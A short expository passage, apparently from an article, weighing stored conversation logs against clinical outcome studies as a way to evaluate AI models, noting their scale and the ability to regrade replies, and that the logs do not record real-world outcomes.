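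The scale of the records is another advantage. OpenAI's study covered nearly 80 times as many conversations as there were patients in the SAPS 3 reference population. Evaluators can also regrade stored replies when they change their definition of failure, whereas a hospital can't go back and take a blood test it skipped in 2002.

But a log of replies does not record outcomes. It can show that a model gave bad legal advice, but not whether the client followed it or lost money. Replaying a single reply also leaves out what the user would have said next, although in early experiments Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating longer exchanges.

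Developers hold most of these logs, so they get most of the advantages of scale. The law firm, however, can record which answers its lawyers corrected and what happened to the clients, which developers usually don't know.
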